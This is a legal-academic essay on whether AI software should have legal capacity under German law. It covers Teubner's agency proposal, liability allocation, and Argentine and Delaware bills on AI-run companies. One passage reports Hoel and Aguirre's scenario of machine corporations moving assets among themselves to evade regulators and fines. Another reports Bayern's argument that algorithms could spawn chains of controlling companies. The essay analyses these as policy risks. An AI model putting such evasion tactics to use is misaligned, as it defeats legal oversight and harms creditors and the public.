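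The prevailing view treats the software as a tool and the offer as the shop's own, so the sale at 2,500 euros is binding. Teubner calls this an untenable fiction, because neither the shop nor the programmer determined the price. He would treat the software as the shop's representative under section 164 of the Civil Code. Under that section, a declaration that a representative makes in the principal's name and within the representative's authority takes effect directly for and against the principal. The shop would therefore still have to deliver the bicycle for 2,500 euros. Section 165 gives Teubner some support. It allows a person with limited capacity to contract, such as a sixteen-year-old, to act as a representative, so the Code already separates the power to bind someone else from the power to bind oneself.

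Critics may object that software cannot intend to make a binding declaration. Teubner replies that the Federal Court of Justice no longer requires conscious intention. It asks whether others may understand the conduct as a binding declaration, and whether the person making it could have recognised this with proper care. Teubner thinks programmers can build knowledge of such norms into software. Auer answers that this does not establish a social norm under which people understand the output as the software's own declaration rather than the shop's. She accuses him of assuming the analogy to supply the intention that the analogy requires.

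Treating the software as a representative could even harm the courier. If the shop had authorised sales only above 3,000 euros, the software would have exceeded its authority. The sale would bind the shop only if the shop approved it afterwards or had created an appearance of authority. Otherwise, the Code would give the courier a claim against the software as an unauthorised representative, but the software has no money. If the software were treated as a tool, the shop would remain bound unless it could set its declaration aside for mistake.

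The difference is larger for the courier's 1,200 euros. A party that breaches a contract owes damages unless it proves that it was not responsible. If the software is a tool, the shop can prove that it took care, and the courier gets nothing. Under section 278, however, a debtor answers for the fault of people it uses to perform its obligations as if the fault were its own. If a human assistant had carelessly recommended the wrong charger, the shop would owe the full amount. Teubner argues that equal treatment requires the same result for software doing the same job.

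The neighbour has no contract with the shop, so cannot rely on section 278. Section 831 covers damage that a helper unlawfully does to outsiders while carrying out a task, but the employer avoids liability by proving that it selected and supervised the helper with care, which the bicycle shop can do. Even if the law recognised the software as a helper, the neighbour would therefore receive no compensation under the present Code. Teubner proposes a further rule that would make operators strictly liable for the unlawful decisions of their software agents.

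| | Software as a tool | Software as representative or helper under the present Code | Teubner's full proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 2,500 euros | Binds the shop | Binds the shop, if within the software's authority | As under the present Code |
| Battery and lost earnings, 1,200 euros | The courier bears the loss | The shop pays | The shop pays |
| Neighbour's motorcycle, 3,000 euros | The neighbour bears the loss | The neighbour bears the loss, because the shop was careful | The shop pays |

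A rule of strict liability for dangerous things could also compensate the neighbour. Teubner thinks such rules are the wrong model, because they cover the lawful use of something physically dangerous, such as a car, and apply whether or not anyone acted unlawfully. A software agent is dangerous because it can make bad decisions, and whether a decision infringes someone's reputation or business, for instance, depends on weighing the interests involved. Existing strict-liability rules also usually exclude purely financial loss, which is often the only damage a trading or advisory program causes.

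### Whether liability requires legal capacity

Auer's main objection is that Teubner moves from a social fact to a legal status without a reason. Even if an organisation or a program is a communicating collective, it does not follow that the law must give it legal capacity. If every genuine social system had to have rights, she argues, symbiotic ecosystems and communities of plants and animals would have to have them too. She adds drily that she would rather give rights to forests, ponds and tidal flats than to artificial communication systems.

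She also denies that liability depends on legal status. Product liability applies to a manufacturer whatever its legal form, and being subject to it does not make anyone a person. Courts could deal with software by adjusting duties of care, rules of attribution and the burden of proof. In the bicycle case, a court could require the shop to prove that the software's advice met the standard of a competent shop assistant, and hold the shop liable if it could not. The courier would then recover 1,200 euros even though the software had no legal capacity. The European Commission's liability experts, who advised against a new kind of person in 2019, recommended a similar rule for software that replaces a human helper.

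Teubner answers that a helper within the meaning of section 278 must have legal capacity, so software needs a limited form of it before the section can apply. This is a defensible interpretation of the present Code, since the section refers to "persons". But Auer has the better argument on this point, because Teubner's answer does not explain why a legislator, or a court reasoning by analogy, could not apply the same rule to software without legal capacity.

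Her objection to compensating the courier at all is weaker. She regards damages as the exception in private law and thinks it normal for people to bear losses for which nobody is responsible. She accepts liability for helpers because the employer can claim the money back from the helper, which gives the helper a reason to be careful. She argues that the threat of such a claim has no effect on software, and that developers can simply program it not to break the rules. But section 278 also affects the employer's choices. If a human assistant's mistakes cost the shop 10,000 euros a year and the software's mistakes cost customers 15,000, a shop liable only for the human has a reason to switch to the software, even though it gives worse advice. Making the shop liable for both removes that reason, but this requires only a liability rule, not partial legal capacity.

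Teubner and Auer also disagree about the constitution. Teubner notes that some opponents invoke human dignity and free will against any legal status for software. He argues that if delegating decisions to algorithms violated the constitution, the state would have to ban it, instead of allowing it and then pretending that no delegation had taken place. Auer replies that only human beings have dignity, and that there is nothing to ban because in law only human beings make autonomous decisions, but this reply assumes the point that Teubner disputes.

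The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn examined the concepts of agency and responsibility behind Teubner's proposal in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte, Handlungsfähigkeit und Verantwortung aus philosophischer Sicht* (2019). Teubner separates the two concepts by treating the software as the agent and holding the operator liable. This avoids the question of whether a program can deserve blame, but section 278 of the Civil Code partly reintroduces it by referring to the helper's fault. Teubner relies on modern private law's tendency to judge fault by outward conduct. A shop assistant who recommends the wrong charger is negligent if a careful assistant would have known better, whatever he was thinking. Yet the Code exempts children under seven from responsibility for damage they cause, however careless their conduct looks. Legal fault therefore still requires some capacity for responsibility, and Teubner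 would need either to show that software has an equivalent or to drop the requirement for software.

### The later scheme

Teubner and Anna Beckers, a professor of private law in Maastricht, expanded the essay into *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* (2022), followed by the revised German edition *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*. The main theoretical addition is "socio-digital institutions", their term for settled social expectations about how algorithms behave in a given role. In the 2023 article, Beckers and Teubner argue that a program's legal status depends on these expectations rather than its technical properties, so the same program may be an instrument in one setting and a representative in another. They also work out who pays, which the original essay left less definite when it set out three kinds of status.

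| Risk | Teubner's original answer | Who pays in the later scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Partial legal capacity for the software agent | The user or operator, with product liability still available against the manufacturer |
| Association | A human-machine association with rights and duties of its own | Normally the producer first, which can recover shares from the other participants according to their benefit and control |
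| Network | A risk pool with compulsory members | A fund financed by the industry, mainly according to market share |

The rules apply in this order, so an injured person can claim from the fund only if neither of the other rules applies. The change is greatest for associations. The German edition still recommends that future legislation make them full legal subjects, but for present law Beckers and Teubner propose holding the network's members liable, which does not require a new legal person. The fund does not require legal personality for the algorithms either. In two of the three situations, then, the later scheme assigns liability without creating a new status, as Auer recommended.

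Teubner and Anna Beckers reserve partial legal capacity for the autonomy risk. They think courts could introduce it without waiting for the legislature, as courts have done for some human associations. One precedent is the Federal Court of Justice's 2001 ruling on the civil-law partnership, although the partnership had human partners who remained liable for its debts.

Beckers and Teubner's main example is a dispute over K1, a computer system that was supposed to predict American stock futures from the mood of investors online. A Hong Kong businessman claimed 23 million dollars from an investment broker after the system's trades lost money, including more than 20 million on a single day in February 2018. Beckers and Teubner would treat K1 as the broker's helper and hold the broker liable for K1's breaches of the investment contract, even if the broker had been careful. They describe the order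 that caused the February loss as unlawful but do not explain which duty it breached. Careful human traders lose money too, so a court would still have to decide what a competent trading system should have done that day.

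## Does a legal person need human beings behind it?

The proposal for an electronic person and Teubner's proposal for partial legal capacity both start from the fact that German law already has persons that are not human. Critics answer that every one of those persons has human beings behind it, whereas a machine acting on its own would have none. But the people behind a legal person may be its founders, its members, those who serve as its organs, or those who benefit from it, and German law treats these groups very differently.

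### Who makes the objection

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee received this objection before Parliament voted in 2017, in a study it had commissioned from the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) argues that legal persons can act in law "solely because there is a human being behind the scenes" and are empty shells without one. If a human being also stands behind the robot, the electronic person is in her view an elaborate construction that achieves nothing. If nobody does, the robot itself has to take part in legal life, which she argues it cannot do without consciousness, feelings or a will of its own.

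The first half of the dilemma would also make one-person companies pointless. The owner of such a company may be its only director, yet the company is useful because it keeps its property and debts apart from the owner's. The second half combines a legal claim with a forecast. A company has no feelings either, so Nevejans's argument must rest on the need for somebody who can decide and sign. In 2016 she thought it would be a long time before a robot could do this without a human being controlling it. Since April 2026, an AI agent called Luna has managed the stock and prices of a San Francisco shop and hired its employees, as Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The practical obstacle is therefore smaller, and the objection now depends more on whether the law must require a human being.

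In the 2018 open letter to the Commission, hundreds of AI and robotics experts called legal personality for a robot "inappropriate whatever the legal status model" (quoted in *Tool or Colleague?*). They rejected the model of the natural person because a robot would then have human rights, the model of the legal person because it presupposes human beings who represent and direct the legal person, and the trust because it needs a human trustee.

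Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, is more concerned with accountability. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman 2026) describes corporations as groups of human beings whose decisions lead back to human agents and shareholders. An AI system may be opaque even to its makers, and he fears that they would hide behind the system if it became a legal person. He does not claim that the concept of a legal person excludes AI systems. He mentions Indian temples, a New Zealand river and the ecosystem of Ecuador as non-human persons, and concludes that most states could make AI systems legal persons but should not do so now.

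In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, direct the objection at companies run entirely by software. They call these "machine corporations" and recommend that natural persons keep control of AI systems. A ban on personhood for AI might not affect a machine corporation, because it could be an ordinary company in every other respect.

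### Founders and members

A legal person needs a founder, but under German law the founder need not be human. A company can found another company or endow a foundation. The chain of founders eventually leads back to human beings, because until recently only humans could draft articles of association or dedicate assets, but those humans need not still be alive. The merchant Jakob Fugger endowed housing for the poor of Augsburg in 1521 and died four years later, and his foundation still runs it. If the objection requires only a human founder, an AI-run company founded by a human would satisfy it.

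Foundations have no members, so a legal person does not need members either. Chesterman's description of corporations as groups of people therefore does not fit all legal persons. An association does need members, and under section 73 of the Civil Code the court withdraws its legal capacity if their number falls below three. But the members may themselves be legal persons, as in an umbrella association of sports clubs.

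The limited liability company (*Gesellschaft mit beschränkter Haftung*, GmbH) is a harder case. Its only shareholder can be another company, but most German lawyers think that a GmbH cannot last if it comes to hold all its own shares. Shareholders appoint the director, can give him instructions and can dismiss him, and nobody would do this in a GmbH without members. German law allows foundations to have no members, but a state authority does part of this work for them.

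### Organs

The statutes are strictest about who may run a company. Under section 6 of the Limited Liability Companies Act (GmbHG) and section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act (AktG), managing directors and members of the management board must be natural persons with full capacity to contract. A sixteen-year-old, another company and an AI system are all ineligible. The same sections bar people for five years after a conviction for certain offences, including deliberately delaying an insolvency filing.

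These restrictions seem to be legislative choices, because related rules differ. The Civil Code contains no such restriction for associations and foundations, and commentators generally accept legal persons on their boards. Section 265 of the AktG expressly allows a legal person to wind up a stock corporation, even though the liquidator takes the board's place. In France, a company can be president of a simplified joint-stock company. The EU regulation on the European Company allows other companies to sit on a European Company's boards where national law permits, but each must name a human being to carry out its duties there.

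However, none of these rules lets a legal person act without a human being. The non-human persons on Chesterman's list also have human representatives. Under New Zealand's statute of 2017, two people act for the Whanganui River. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that in such cases the legal person is really an organisation of human beings with duties towards the river. This is hard to reconcile with the New Zealand statute, which describes the legal person as a living whole that includes the river, but human beings act for it on either reading. Thomas Hobbes had already described this arrangement in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter that Nevejans cites on the word "person". He wrote that a church, a hospital or a bridge can have a rector, master or overseer who acts in its name.

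A legal person can nevertheless exist for a time without organs. If the only director of a GmbH dies, the company still owns its property and owes its debts, though nobody can sign for it until the shareholders appoint a successor. A legal person therefore needs people serving as its organs in order to act, but not in order to have rights. Whether software could act in their place is an open question.

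A legislature that allowed this would have to change much more than the two sections on directors. German law often holds a legal person responsible by attributing a human being's conduct to it. Under section 31 of the Civil Code, a club is liable for wrongs that its board commits, and most of those wrongs require intent or negligence. Under section 30 of the Regulatory Offences Act, the authorities can fine a company if somebody in a leading position has committed an offence. As it stands, that section would not apply if software held every leading position, even though the company could do the same harm. Much of company law therefore depends on human organs, although they are not part of the concept of a legal person.

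Hoel and Aguirre are also concerned about losing the threat of prison. As Markovic (2026) explains in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, a machine corporation that breaks the law faces a fine or dissolution at worst, because there is nobody to imprison. Suppose that breaking an environmental rule saves a company 10 million euros, the fine is 30 million and the authorities catch one offender in five. The expected fine is 6 million, so breaking the rule pays. A human director would also have to consider the risk of prison. A fine above 50 million euros would remove the expected profit, but only if the company still had the money when the fine was collected. In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, thousands of machine corporations registered in the Marshall Islands move their assets to one another as soon as a regulator acts against one of them.

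The scenario combines two problems, since human owners can also move assets between shell companies. A human director gives the state someone to punish, which is a policy reason for the German rule. But the rule does not guarantee that the director is in charge. The shareholders of a GmbH can give its director binding instructions, and they might instruct him to carry out whatever a program recommends. He would still be personally responsible for filing for insolvency on time, but he would make few decisions. Section 76 of the AktG goes further by requiring the management board to run the company on its own responsibility. Hoel and Aguirre likewise demand at least one identifiable human being with real control over each company, but they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the person in control.

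### Beneficiaries

No human being needs to have a claim on a foundation's money, and its purpose can be to protect wolves or preserve a ruined castle. People may benefit indirectly when wolves survive, but if that were enough to meet the requirement that a legal person have human beings behind it, the requirement would exclude almost nothing, since people also benefit when an automated shop sells them bicycles.

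On the prevailing view among German lawyers, a foundation may not exist merely to preserve and increase its own assets, because its purpose must lie outside itself. An AI system could therefore not run a foundation that only accumulated money, though spending the money on wolves would satisfy this requirement.

| Must they be human? | Registered association | Foundation | GmbH |
|---|---|---|---|
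| Founders | No | No | No |
| Members or owners | No, but it needs at least three members | It has none | No, but it needs a shareholder |
| Board or directors | Not expressly, and commentators accept legal persons | Not expressly, and commentators accept legal persons | Yes |
| Beneficiaries | No | No, but the purpose must lie outside the foundation | No |

German law firmly requires human beings only as directors of a company, and similar rules apply to the management board of a stock corporation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) claims that a corporation's legal responsibility ultimately remains tied to identifiable humans. This accurately describes how companies work now, but it depends on rules of this kind, and some legislatures are already considering whether to relax them.

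### Argentina's company-law bill

On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace Argentina's general companies law. The bill would allow "automated companies", which the government also calls non-human corporations. These companies would be run by AI agents or robots and could make contracts and hold assets. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that human shareholders would be optional.

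The bill also has eight articles on decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which run on rules recorded in blockchain software. The DAO is the bill's most autonomous form of company, but according to Stanciuc it would still need two human beings. A promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and a legal representative would bind the company whenever an act needed a person's signature. The bill therefore drops the need for members but keeps a human founder and part of a human organ. It keeps only part because a representative who just signs documents need not have made the decisions in them.

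A draft law in Delaware makes nearly the opposite choice by letting AI agents be the legally recognised managers of a new type of company, which the state would test under supervision. Cawley (2026) reports in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* that the plan would still require one human being, and Hoel and Aguirre describe the company as having a single member. If that member is the required human being, Delaware would require a human owner but not a human manager. Nobody had introduced the draft in the state's General Assembly by mid-November, and it had cleared a legislative subcommittee by early December.

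An announcement in August 2026 added to the Argentine plan that an automated company would need a responsible natural or legal person. The words "or legal" weaken this safeguard. An automated company A could name company B as its responsible person. If B is a German GmbH, it has a human director. But if B is another automated company, it needs a responsible person too and can name C, and so on. A and B might even name each other, and both would then comply with the wording although no human being was responsible for either.

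Software might extend a chain of companies by itself. *Human Indignity* (2018) recounts an argument by the American law professor Shawn Bayern that anyone can put an algorithm in control of a limited liability company, and that the algorithm could then form more companies and put other algorithms in control of them. Creditors would gain little from a longer chain if each company in it had hardly any money.

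A legislature can stop the regress by requiring a natural person at a fixed point in the chain. British law has allowed companies to sit on one another's boards, but the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. Even then, one human being could serve ten thousand automated companies without supervising any of them. In Germany, section 100 of the AktG generally bars anyone from sitting on more than ten supervisory boards, and a statute on automated companies could set a similar limit.

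The Argentine bill has not become law. Markovic's article of 7 December 2026 still describes it as a proposal. In *Resolución Nº 14*, the Senado de la Provincia de Corrientes, a provincial senate, objects to the pending bill on the ground that it may infringe the powers of the provinces. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and includes human responsibility in its title. Argentina's legislators are thus considering more than one version of the human requirement, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the concept of a legal person settles whether one needs human beings behind it.

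### An AI with interests of its own

Alexander and colleagues object that the corporate form may be the wrong one for AI systems, whereas the writers discussed so far ask whether it gives them too much. They distinguish persons created by law, such as companies, from persons the law recognises because of their nature, such as human beings. A company is a way of arranging relations among people who already exist, and the state can abolish it. They expect some future AI systems to fit badly into the category of objects, for instance if people want to marry their companion robots, leave them an inheritance or emancipate them. Corporate personality does not provide for marriage or emancipation.

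If an AI system ran a company, the company would hold the rights, and the system would presumably be something the company owned or licensed. If the owners dissolved the company, the liquidator could sell or delete the system. The corporate form would protect the company's creditors, but it would not protect any interest the system might have in continuing to exist.

The same separation between company and manager weakens one of Hoel's warnings. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) writes that an AI running a company "inherits all those rights", including American companies' right to spend money on elections. In law, though, a manager only exercises the company's rights and loses that power when dismissed. The warning is much stronger for a company without members, because there might be nobody who could dismiss the AI.

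A German founder could do more for an AI system by endowing a foundation to preserve it, as one might for a rare breed of cattle. The board would then have to look after the system, but the system could not sue if the board neglected it.

Alexander and colleagues treat the distinction between subjects and objects of law as binary, but in German law the civil-law partnership and the unborn child have capacity for some purposes only. They also side with Savigny when they say that the law constitutes companies but recognises human beings, since Gierke thought that the law recognises both. Their main point still holds, because even Gierke did not think that an association could marry.

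Hoel and Aguirre accept much the same distinction between two kinds of person. They disagree about whether AI could qualify for the natural kind, which in their view requires a unified and lasting consciousness with good and bad experiences. They think current systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness those systems did have would be the wrong kind. Alexander and colleagues would consider only suitably advanced systems that one can tell apart as individuals. On either view, whether an AI system qualified would depend on what it is like, not on who founded, owned or managed a company around it.
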